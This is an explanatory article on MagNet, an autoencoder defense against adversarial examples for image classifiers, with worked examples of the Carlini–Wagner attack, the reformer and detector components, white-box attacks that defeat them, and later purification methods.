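# MagNet: an autoencoder defense against adversarial examples and its reliance on a random, secret choice

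## Adversarial examples, transfer and autoencoders

MagNet is a defense for neural networks that classify images. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen (2017) proposed it in *MagNet* to counter adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. MagNet sits in front of the network it protects, the target classifier, without modifying it. One part rejects inputs that look unlike ordinary images, and another rewrites the remaining inputs before the target classifier receives them. Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker who knows all the defense's parameters can defeat it, but they argued that a defender who trains several versions and picks one at random can hold off an attacker who doesn't know them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past the defense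 more than 99% of the time without knowing its parameters. Both papers build on ideas that were already standard in 2017.

### Logits, distances and targets

An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class from an image's pixel values. Z(x)ᵢ denotes the logit of class i for the image x. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the largest logit. Logits have no natural unit, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. If one class's logit is 1 higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as large.

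Meng and Chen, and later Carlini and Wagner, used two collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. In 2017, good classifiers got over 99% of MNIST right but at best about 95% of CIFAR-10.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks. In every network they studied, they found an adversarial example very close to every image they tried. When they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half of the digits still got the right label, whereas adversarial digits with a sixteenth of that distortion never did. Meng and Chen add to the definition the condition that the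 input must not occur naturally for the task, so an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong is an error but not an adversarial example.

"Slightly" needs a measure. The usual ones are the Lp distances, which apply to the list of pixel changes v = x′ − x between the original image x and the altered image x′:

‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change, which is the L∞ distance. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, and does not strictly come from the formula. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker brightens the first pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.3 and darkens the third by 0.4. The L0 distance is 2, the L1 distance 0.7, the L2 distance √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ distance 0.4. Carlini and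 Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these distances matches human perception exactly. Distortion figures in the work on MagNet are mostly L2 distances.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance (for example, a 7 must be classified as a 2) and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily and need smaller changes, so Meng and Chen tested MagNet on them as the worse case for a defender. Carlini and Wagner concentrate on targeted attacks.

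### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The most powerful attack that Meng and Chen knew of came from that 2016 paper by Carlini and Wagner. Its L2 version turns the search for an adversarial example into a minimization. For an original image x and a target class t, it looks for the image x′ that makes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

as small as possible, where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance, so it penalizes visible change. The second term concerns the label. Inside f, the target's logit is subtracted from the largest of the other logits, so the difference is positive while another class leads and negative once the target class leads. The outer maximum stops this difference from falling below −κ, where κ (kappa) is the attack's confidence. This makes f a hinge loss, a function that slopes down and then runs flat. Once the target class leads by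 κ, a bigger lead doesn't lower the loss, and only reducing the distance does.

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the minimum is so close to the original image that the label stays the same, and if c is too large, the image changes more than it needs to. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. For each value of c, it runs gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the total and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations in their comparisons. A change of variables, x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

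Using logits instead of probabilities in f matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets and the change of variables above, three of the versions built on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images, while the logit version succeeded on every image. The target's probability barely responds to pixel changes near the original image but responds sharply near the border between two classes, so no single c suits the whole path. Logits change at a much steadier rate.

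To see what κ does, suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and ship gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, and the attacker's target is "dog". The largest non-target logit is the cat's, so f = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, whatever κ is. If gradient descent then reaches an altered photograph with logits 3.0, 3.2 and 0.4, the label changes to "dog" and the difference is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2.

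With κ = 0, f = max(−0.2, 0) = 0, its floor, so the distance term pulls the image back toward the original until cat and dog are nearly tied. With κ = 1, f = max(−0.2, −1) = −0.2, which is still 0.8 above its floor of −1. The descent has to continue until the dog leads by a full point, for example with scores of 2.7, 3.7 and 0.4. In probabilities, the first altered image is 53% dog and 44% cat, and the second is 71% dog and 26% cat. The wider lead requires a larger change to the photograph.

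*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library that includes the attack, gives the loss in a form that makes the condition clearer. It adds κ to the difference and sets the minimum to zero, so the loss is zero exactly when the target's logit exceeds every other by at least κ. The untargeted version that Meng and Chen used instead subtracts the largest wrong-class logit from the true class's logit.

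### Transfer

An adversarial example made on one model often works on another. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker develop examples on a substitute instead of the target model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied transfer between different kinds of machine-learning model, then attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

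Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer on MNIST. They split the training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and trained a third network on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. Adversarial examples that fooled the first network every time fooled the second 26% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the same alterations from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, these two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the digits, so the high error rates depended on the direction of the alterations as well as their size.

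People expected a larger margin to help adversarial examples transfer, roughly because two networks that learn the same task place the border between cat and dog in similar but not identical positions. An image that has only just crossed the first network's border may still lie on the correct side of the second's. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that an example made with κ = 0 is fragile even on its own network. Any further slight change may undo it, while an image well past the border can tolerate some change.

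In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner tested whether a larger margin helps adversarial examples transfer. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the data, and made adversarial examples on the first while raising κ from 0 to 40. The share that also fooled the second rose steadily until κ reached about 20 and then stayed near 100%. This is good evidence that margin helps, at least between two ordinary networks on an easy dataset. It doesn't explain why the networks' borders lie so close together, and a lead in one network's logits doesn't guarantee a lead in another's. Against MagNet, Carlini and Wagner set κ to only 1, also to help the examples transfer.

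### Autoencoders

MagNet's own components are autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input at its output. It has two halves: an encoder e, which maps an image x to a set of internal values (the hidden representation), and a decoder d, which maps those values back to an image. The output is therefore ae(x) = d(e(x)). Training adjusts both halves to shrink the mismatch between images and their copies, and the common measure of mismatch is the mean squared error,

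MSE(x, ae(x)) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − ae(x)ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values, 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image with its three color channels. This is the squared L2 distance between the image and its copy, divided by n, and training minimizes its average over the training images. (Meng and Chen name this loss, though the formula they print for it leaves out the square.)

An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly would be useless here. Designers prevent this by restricting the hidden representation, often by making it smaller than the image, or by adding noise to the training inputs and training the network to output the clean image. The autoencoder then has to rely on regularities in its training images, so one trained on handwritten digits should copy a new digit well and a picture of a tiger badly. Training requires neither labels nor adversarial examples.

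### Defenses in 2017

Defensive distillation was the prominent defense of the period. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained two networks of the same design. They trained the first on the labelled images with a softmax at a raised temperature T, which divides the logits by T and so produces less extreme probabilities. They trained the second at the same temperature to match those probabilities instead of the labels, then set T back to 1 for deployment. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

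The protection lasted less than a year. In July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a modified version of a standard attack could produce a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their longer paper that August explained why the defense failed. A network trained at T = 100 and run at T = 1 has logits roughly a hundred times larger than usual. Softmax then returns almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the gradient that earlier attacks followed becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

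Those attacks had stalled even though adversarial examples still existed. The new L2 attack, which works on the logits, found one for every image. With random targets, distillation increased the average L2 distance to the adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called the benefit marginal, although the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled. They also broke distillation by transfer, using examples made on an ordinary network at κ = 40 to fool the distilled one as well. By May 2017, two of distillation's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), had accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade it, and they proposed a repaired version.

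Other defenses trained on adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the defender generates some and teaches the classifier their correct labels. Several groups instead trained a second network to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Meng and Chen objected that both approaches tie the defense to the process that generated its training examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed a worse problem, that an attacker who knows about a detector can evade it. They rebuilt a detector by Gong and colleagues, which recognized adversarial MNIST digits with 98% accuracy when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When they included the detector in the attack's objective, every attempt succeeded, with an average distortion of 2.31, about a tenth more than an unprotected network required. They also evaded nine other detection methods.

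MagNet had two attractions. Its users would not have to change or retrain a classifier, which distillation and adversarial training both required, and could put the same kind of defense in front of many different networks. They also would not have to guess which attack was coming, because the autoencoders learn from ordinary images alone. Distillation had offered that second advantage too, and Papernot and McDaniel still called it the method's "most appealing aspect" after the attacks had succeeded. Distillation's failure led Meng and Chen to doubt that anyone knew how to build a classifier that stays robust when the attacker has all its parameters, so they looked for a defense that would work when the attacker does not have them all.

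## The reformer: moving an input toward ordinary data

The reformer is the part of MagNet that changes an image before the target classifier receives it. Its design relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that ordinary data occupy a thin region, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. For example, a 28 by 28 picture is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and stroke thickness. Meng and Chen describe the hypothesis as a speculation among researchers, but they adopt it and infer that adversarial examples lie off the manifold with high probability.

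Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier gets adversarial examples wrong. Some lie far from the manifold of ordinary data, like a picture with no digit in it given to a digit classifier, and the classifier has to label them anyway. Others lie close to the manifold, but the classifier may still generalize poorly there. MagNet uses detectors to reject distant inputs and the reformer to move nearby ones back toward the manifold. Its name comes from a comparison of the manifold to a magnet, which attracts nearby iron particles but can't move distant ones.

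### Two requirements, and why noise fails them

An ideal reformer, in their account, leaves the classification of ordinary images unchanged, and it changes adversarial examples enough to bring them close to ordinary ones. The simplest candidate adds random noise to every pixel and clips the result to the valid range:

r(x) = clip(x + ε · y), with each yᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

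Meng and Chen rejected adding noise to the input because this method doesn't use information about where ordinary data lie, so it randomly alters both ordinary and adversarial images.

They report no test of it, but Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already tried something close on MNIST. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and hidden layers of a convolutional network corrected its answers on more than 35% of adversarial digits and slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones. Blurring did a little better. A wide blur cut the network's error on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8% and raised its error on ordinary digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Both crude alterations undid some attacks, but neither brought the error on adversarial digits close to the error on ordinary ones.

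Neither requirement involves the correct label of an adversarial example. A reformer that moved an altered 7 onto the part of the manifold where the 1s lie would bring it close to ordinary images, but the classifier would still get it wrong. Meng and Chen also leave the label out of their stated assumption, which is that some function can output an image that looks close to the input and lies closer to the manifold.

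### The networks

MagNet uses a very small autoencoder as its reformer. The autoencoder's layers are convolutions, which compute each output value from a 3 by 3 patch of the previous layer, using the same set of weights, called a filter, everywhere in the image. The MNIST reformer applies one three-filter layer, halves the image's width and height by averaging blocks of four values, applies two more three-filter layers, enlarges the result to full size, and finishes with a three-filter layer and a single-filter layer that outputs the digit image. Every convolution ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps values between 0 and 1. Including one bias per filter, the network has 310 adjustable numbers.

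The CIFAR-10 reformer has only three convolutions and never shrinks the image. (Meng and Chen's table lists one filter for the last convolution, but a color image needs three.) The MNIST network compresses 784 pixels into 588 internal values, a mild restriction. The CIFAR-10 network has as many internal values as inputs, 3,072, so its shape does not stop it from learning to copy its input, which *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) warns against.

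Meng and Chen therefore trained the CIFAR-10 reformer as a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover clean images from noisy ones. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 6 brightness levels out of 255. Across an image's 3,072 values, this gives an L2 distance of about 1.4, roughly four times the 0.33 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST reformer was trained only on clean digits, and its only other restraint was a tiny penalty on large weights.

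The reformers met the first requirement fairly well. When Meng and Chen put single reformers of a slightly wider design in front of their CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.6% to about 89%.

### What training rewards

Training rewards only good copies of ordinary images, so whatever the network does to an input off the manifold is a by-product.

For a denoising autoencoder there is some reason to expect a useful by-product. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what such a network would compute if it had unlimited capacity and data. If p(x) is the probability density of ordinary data and σ the standard deviation of the noise, then for small σ the best output is

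r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

The gradient ∇ log p(x) points in the direction where the density rises fastest, so the network moves its input toward denser data. This happens because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those candidates, weighted by probability, and that average lies on the side of the noisy image where ordinary images are more common.

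The theorem describes an ideal network, in the limit of vanishing noise, at points where the density isn't zero, and real networks can do worse. Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder several times on points along a two-dimensional spiral and showed the two best-looking results, in which the outputs moved toward the nearest arm. In another run, which used too little noise, the outputs were good close to the spiral but erratic further out, because the network had seen hardly any training points there. Adding more noise usually fixed this, although too much noise blurs the network's estimate of the data distribution.

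Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found another kind of failure. They trained an autoencoder with only two internal values on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for images that it copied too well. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the best-copied training digit had an error of 8.47. A reformer that behaved this way would pass the strange image on almost unchanged. The failure didn't appear in every training run, and they found sigmoid networks, like MagNet's, less prone to it than the more common kind. They worry that a user can't tell from ordinary data whether a particular network has the problem.

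### A two-pixel example

Images with two pixels show what a reformer can and can't do. Call the pixels' brightness a and b, and suppose ordinary images always have a = b, so the data manifold is a diagonal line. The classifier labels an image "light" if the score 3a − b − 1 is positive and "dark" if it is negative. For ordinary images the score is 2a − 1, which puts the border at a brightness of 0.5. Suppose people would put the border at 0.4, so the classifier is slightly wrong.

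The image (0.6, 0.6) has a score of 0.2. The score falls fastest if a drops by three units for every unit that b rises, and it reaches zero at (0.54, 0.62). The distance between these two points is √(0.06² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.063, and moving slightly farther in the same direction changes the label to "dark".

A reformer in front of the classifier can replace both pixels with their average. This turns (0.54, 0.62) into (0.58, 0.58), which has a score of 0.16, so the label is "light" again. Most of the attack consisted of making the pixels unequal, and averaging removes that difference, leaving only a drop of 0.02 in average brightness.

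An attacker who knows about the reformer can attack the reformer and classifier together. The score of the averaged image is a + b − 1, so making the pixels unequal doesn't help. The smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers both pixels equally, to (0.5, 0.5), a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. Slightly beyond that point the label is "dark", although people would still call the image light. (Meng and Chen's definition excludes images that occur naturally, but (0.50, 0.48) also works and isn't on the diagonal.) The reformer has more than doubled the change needed for an attack, but an adversarial example still exists. An attacker who only pushed further in the original direction would have to reach (0.3, 0.7), a distance of 0.316, so knowing about the reformer more than halves the change needed to defeat it.

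Averaging is a good reformer for these images, but training on clean data alone would give no reason to prefer it. Compare it with two alternatives:

| Output of the reformer | Error on ordinary images | Error per pixel after noise of variance σ² | Distance needed from (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b), a plain copy | 0 | σ² | 0.063 |
| the average, in both pixels | 0 | σ²/2 | 0.141 |
| 2a − b, in both pixels | 0 | 5σ² | 0.045 |

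All three reformers reproduce ordinary images perfectly. The one that outputs 2a − b also puts every input exactly on the diagonal, as a projection would, but it exaggerates any difference between the pixels and makes the attack easier than with no defense. When noise is added in training, averaging has the smallest error of the three. If ordinary images are spread evenly along the diagonal, averaging is the best possible denoiser. The noise that Meng and Chen added for CIFAR-10 therefore pushes the reformer toward averaging as well as preventing plain copying. Their MNIST reformer had no such push and was constrained only by the small size of its network.

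### The white-box concession

An attacker who has all the reformer's parameters can still use the Carlini–Wagner attack. The reformer r followed by the classifier's logits Z is a single function, Z(r(x)), and gradients can pass back through each of its operations. The attacker replaces Z(x′) with Z(r(x′)) in the Carlini–Wagner loss and runs the same gradient descent. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the classifier's score is (3, −1) at the classifier's input. Passing it back through the averaging step gives (1, 1), so the attacker lowers both pixels equally.

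Meng and Chen accept this, and one slide from their talk is headed "Whitebox defense is not practical" (Meng and Chen, in *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*). They reason that MagNet turns the target classifier into a new classifier, and that any classifier that sometimes disagrees with people has adversarial examples. To have none, or hardly any, it would have to agree with people on almost every image off the manifold, and they see no evidence that anyone will build such a classifier soon. In the two-pixel example, the averaging reformer and the classifier together would make no mistakes, and so have no adversarial examples, if people also judged every image by its average brightness and drew the line at 0.5.

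This argument addresses whether adversarial examples exist, but not how far they are from ordinary images. A classifier may fail only on images that nobody would mistake for the original, and a defense that forced attackers to use such images would be worth having. Meng and Chen's own experiment is therefore stronger evidence. They removed the detectors, because the standard attack can't handle several networks that make separate decisions, and ran the attack at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 against each of eight reformers. When the defender used the same reformer that the attacker had trained on, accuracy was 0.0% for seven of them and 0.1% for the eighth. They don't report how much more distortion this took than an attack on the classifier alone.

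Carlini and Wagner report that a similar defense, APE-GAN, did further damage to their adversarial examples, much as the 2a − b reformer does. APE-GAN also rewrites images before classification, but its designers trained it on adversarial examples, with a second network that judges whether the output looks natural. Carlini and Wagner included the rewriting network in their loss and succeeded on every image, with 6% more distortion than on an undefended network for MNIST and 67% more for CIFAR-10. On average, APE-GAN's "recovered" images were about a third further from the originals than the adversarial images had been.

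### Gu and Rigazio's stacked network

Gu and Rigazio had run the same kind of attack three years before MagNet, and their result was worse for the defender. They trained autoencoders to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave original digits unchanged. Each autoencoder removed at least 90% of the errors caused by existing adversarial examples, including examples made on networks not used in its training.

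They then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network. On all four of the networks they tried, the new adversarial examples needed less distortion than those made against the classifier alone. By their per-pixel measure, the average distortion fell from 0.084 to 0.049 on one small network and from 0.095 to 0.038 on the convolutional one. The figures are rough because they fixed the constant c for each network instead of searching for the best value for each image, but the drops were large, ranging from 41% to 60%.

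MagNet's reformer is closer to the second autoencoder Gu and Rigazio tried, a denoising autoencoder trained without adversarial examples. With training noise of standard deviation 0.1, it cut the error on adversarial digits from nearly 100% to between 4.9% and 11.5%, depending on the classifier. Gu and Rigazio report that it had the same weakness as their first autoencoder once it was stacked on a classifier, but they don't give the distortions.

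Gu and Rigazio's results don't hold for every reformer, since Carlini and Wagner's figures show that APE-GAN made attacks harder. The size of the network may matter. Gu and Rigazio's first autoencoder had about 467,000 weights, compared with a few hundred in MagNet's, so it could behave oddly in many more ways on inputs unlike its training data. Their own explanation was that an autoencoder trained without any knowledge of the classification task has more blind spots with respect to that task. They concluded that defenders should train the whole system together, and proposed a classifier with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes in its input. This raised the distortion needed to fool the first of those networks from 0.084 to 0.107, and the error on ordinary digits from 1.8% to 2.3%. It also required retraining the classifier, which Meng and Chen wanted to avoid.

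### Later reformers

Researchers have kept proposing reformers, now usually called adversarial purification, and some are similar to MagNet's. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small convolutional autoencoder on clean pictures of vehicles and put it in front of a network that locates objects. Their attack added a computer-generated texture to the pictures, which cut the network's mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, from 0.289 to 0.164. The autoencoder raised it only to 0.170. It slightly lowered a stricter version of the score that requires accurate outlines, which Song and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder losing fine detail. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder.

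Other proposals change the training objective. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) responds to MagNet's failure against white-box attacks by applying adversarial training to the autoencoder alone, so that defenders can still put it in front of different classifiers. MAEP, the method in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), combines the reconstruction loss with a second loss that rewards the network for removing adversarial changes.

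*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025), a defense for software that reads text in images, still trains only on unaltered images. It uses two autoencoders in a row. The first has an extra loss based on topology, the study of properties such as connectedness and loops that survive stretching. For each batch of training images, the loss penalizes differences between how the images group together in pixel space and how their hidden representations group together. Kumar and colleagues motivate the loss by the strokes and loops of written characters, but it depends on distances between whole images, not on the shape of any single letter.

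The second autoencoder adjusts the output of the first to suit the classifier. Its loss includes the classifier's error on the correct labels, while the classifier stays fixed. This addresses Gu and Rigazio's complaint and keeps MagNet's main convenience, although the defender now has to train the reformer for a particular classifier. An auxiliary module also feeds the first autoencoder's hidden representation into the second. Kumar and colleagues freeze the second autoencoder's encoder at the start of training to make the system use this connection.

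Against a strong Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines two kinds of error, was 4% without a defense, 49% with the first autoencoder and 75% with the full system. Among attacks adapted to the defense, one that averages gradients over random transformations succeeded on only 9% of MNIST images. But BPDA, which replaces steps that block gradients with smooth approximations, succeeded on 81%, and on 84% of images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the 9% figure, but an attacker can choose the method that works, so the BPDA figures are a better measure of the system's protection.

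*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single pass through an autoencoder with a search. For each candidate image, the method adds noise, removes it with a trained denoiser, and measures how far the result is from the candidate, averaged over many noise samples. It searches within a fixed distance of the input for the image with the lowest average error. Because the denoiser's mistakes can create narrow false minima, the search scores each candidate by the highest average error in a small neighborhood around it.

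Under some assumptions, Hoang and colleagues prove that as the noise shrinks, this search ends at a local peak in the density of ordinary data, rather than just anywhere on the manifold. If most two-pixel images had a brightness near 0.3 or 0.7, the search could move the attacked image from (0.54, 0.62) toward (0.7, 0.7), well away from the classifier's border, whereas averaging moves it only to (0.58, 0.58). In tests where the attacker knew everything about the defense, including the exact noise samples it used, Hoang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier purification methods.

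## The detectors and how they share the work with the reformer

MagNet checks each input with one or more detectors and reforms only the inputs they accept. Meng and Chen designed two kinds of detector, both of which compare an image with an autoencoder's copy of it. One compares the pixels of the two versions, and the other compares the target classifier's outputs for them.

### Reconstruction error

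The first kind measures how badly an autoencoder copies the input x:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

An autoencoder should copy unfamiliar inputs badly, so Meng and Chen use its reconstruction error to estimate how far an input is from the data manifold. The detector rejects the input if the error is above a threshold. The estimate can be badly wrong. For example, Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder copied a strange image better than any real digit.

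The choice of p affects which errors count most. Suppose one copy gets a single pixel wrong by 0.5, and another gets 100 pixels wrong by 0.01 each. The second copy has the larger L1 error (1.0 versus 0.5), but the first has the larger L2 error (0.5 versus 0.1). Meng and Chen found that one detector of each type was enough to cover both cases.

A low threshold catches slightly altered images but also rejects more ordinary ones. The defender therefore chooses a permitted false-positive rate, the share of ordinary images the detector may wrongly reject. The defender then runs the detector on a validation set of ordinary images kept out of training and sets the threshold as low as that rate allows. (Meng and Chen write "highest" instead of "lowest", but raising the threshold never causes more rejections, so there is no highest value.) MindSpore (2019), Huawei's machine-learning framework, includes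 code for both detectors that sorts the validation scores and counts down from the largest. With 5,000 validation images and a permitted rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-largest score, so a handful of badly copied images determines it.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the averaging reformer can also serve as the detector's autoencoder. The L1 error is then the difference between the two pixels, which is zero for ordinary images and 0.08 for the attacked image (0.54, 0.62). But the image (0.50, 0.48), which fools the reformer and classifier together, has an error of only 0.02. Its error is small because the attack moves the image almost parallel to the diagonal, and the detector measures only distance from the diagonal.

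### Comparing the classifier's outputs

Some adversarial examples have small reconstruction errors. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's output could still change a lot when they replaced such an image with its copy, whereas for ordinary images it usually changed little. Their second detector measures this change. Let P be the classifier's probabilities for x, Q its probabilities for ae(x), and M the average of the two. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

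JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

It is zero when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when they have no class in common.

Take a classifier with two classes, dog and cat. For a certain photograph, the dog's logit is 2 higher than the cat's, and for the autoencoder's copy it is only 1 higher. Softmax gives P = (0.881, 0.119) and Q = (0.731, 0.269), so M = (0.806, 0.194). Then

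KL(P ‖ M) = 0.881 ln(0.881/0.806) + 0.119 ln(0.119/0.194) ≈ 0.020

KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.731 ln(0.731/0.806) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.194) ≈ 0.016

and the divergence is half their sum, about 0.018.

This detector works poorly when softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. Meng and Chen observed that the copy's probability for that class is then also close to 1, so the divergence is close to zero even if the logits have changed a lot. They fixed this by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, as defensive distillation did for another purpose.

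MagNet calls this a numerical problem, but the temperature also changes which images look suspicious. The table gives the divergence for four invented images in the two-class example. The second column gives the original winning class's lead in logits before and after the autoencoder, and a negative lead means the label has changed.

| Image | Lead before → after | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
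| Ordinary, ambiguous | 2 → 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| Ordinary, clear | 20 → 18 | about 0 | 0.0006 | 0.00007 |
| Adversarial, low confidence | 1 → −1 | 0.11 | 0.0012 | 0.00008 |
| Adversarial, high confidence | 80 → 40 | about 0 | 0.0056 | 0.018 |

Without a temperature (T = 1), any threshold that lets the ambiguous photograph through also lets the high-confidence adversarial example through. At T = 40, that adversarial example scores more than 200 times higher than either ordinary image. The low-confidence example stands out at T = 1, but at T = 40 it scores almost the same as the clear photograph. At a low temperature the score mostly reflects changes near the border between two classes, and at a high temperature it mostly reflects how far the logits have moved, wherever they started.

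Meng and Chen found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. A low temperature worked better against low-confidence examples and a high one against high-confidence examples, so they used two of these detectors, with T = 10 and T = 40. Training the autoencoder doesn't involve the target classifier, but computing these detectors' scores does, so a defender who changes classifiers has to set their thresholds again.

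### The full pipeline and its cost

An input first goes to all the detectors. If any detector's score is above its threshold, MagNet rejects the input without labeling it. Otherwise the reformer rewrites the input, and the target classifier labels the result.

For MNIST, Meng and Chen used two reconstruction-error detectors and no divergence detector. The L1 detector's autoencoder had the same design as the reformer, and the L2 detector's had three convolutions and did not shrink the image. They allowed each detector to reject 0.1% of the validation images. For CIFAR-10, they used one L1 detector, allowed to reject 0.5%, and the two divergence detectors, allowed to reject 1%.

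With MagNet in place, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the first reduction negligible and the second small. That is reasonable for MNIST, where the difference is three of the 1,000 digits they say they tested. On CIFAR-10, the share of ordinary images without a correct label rose from 9.4% to 13.2%, an increase of two fifths. Single reformers with a slightly wider design lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, which suggests the detectors cause more than half of the loss. The detectors' permitted rejection rates allow for this, since the three could together reject 2.5% of ordinary images if they never rejected the same one.

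Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, trained their own copy of MagNet and found similar drops in accuracy on ordinary images, from 99.42% to 99.13% on MNIST and from 86.91% to 83.33% on CIFAR-10. Adding the two divergence detectors to the MNIST version lowered accuracy to 97.75%. The extra detectors stopped more attacks but more than doubled the number of ordinary digits that MagNet got wrong or rejected.

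Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an ordinary image only if it gives the right label, but on an adversarial example if it either gives the right label or rejects the image. A system that rejected everything would therefore score 100% on adversarial examples and 0% on ordinary images, so MagNet's accuracy on adversarial examples means little without its accuracy on ordinary ones. Counting rejections as correct makes sense where a person can look at the rejected images, but less sense for a car that has to react to a road sign.

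### Low, middle and high confidence

Meng and Chen argue that MagNet's detectors and reformer compensate for each other's weaknesses. When the attack's confidence κ is low, the adversarial example stays close to the manifold, and the reformer can usually restore the right label. When κ is high, the attack has to change the image more. The reformer then often fails, but the reconstruction error is large enough for a detector to flag the image.

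Meng and Chen tested this with Carlini–Wagner examples made on the unprotected classifier, with κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. As κ rose on CIFAR-10, the reformer corrected fewer examples and the detectors rejected more. Overall accuracy dipped in the middle of the range because the detectors weren't yet rejecting enough of the examples the reformer failed to correct. They call the dip a "window of opportunity" for the attacker, though accuracy stayed above 80%. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99% with no visible dip, which they attribute to a stronger classifier and defense.

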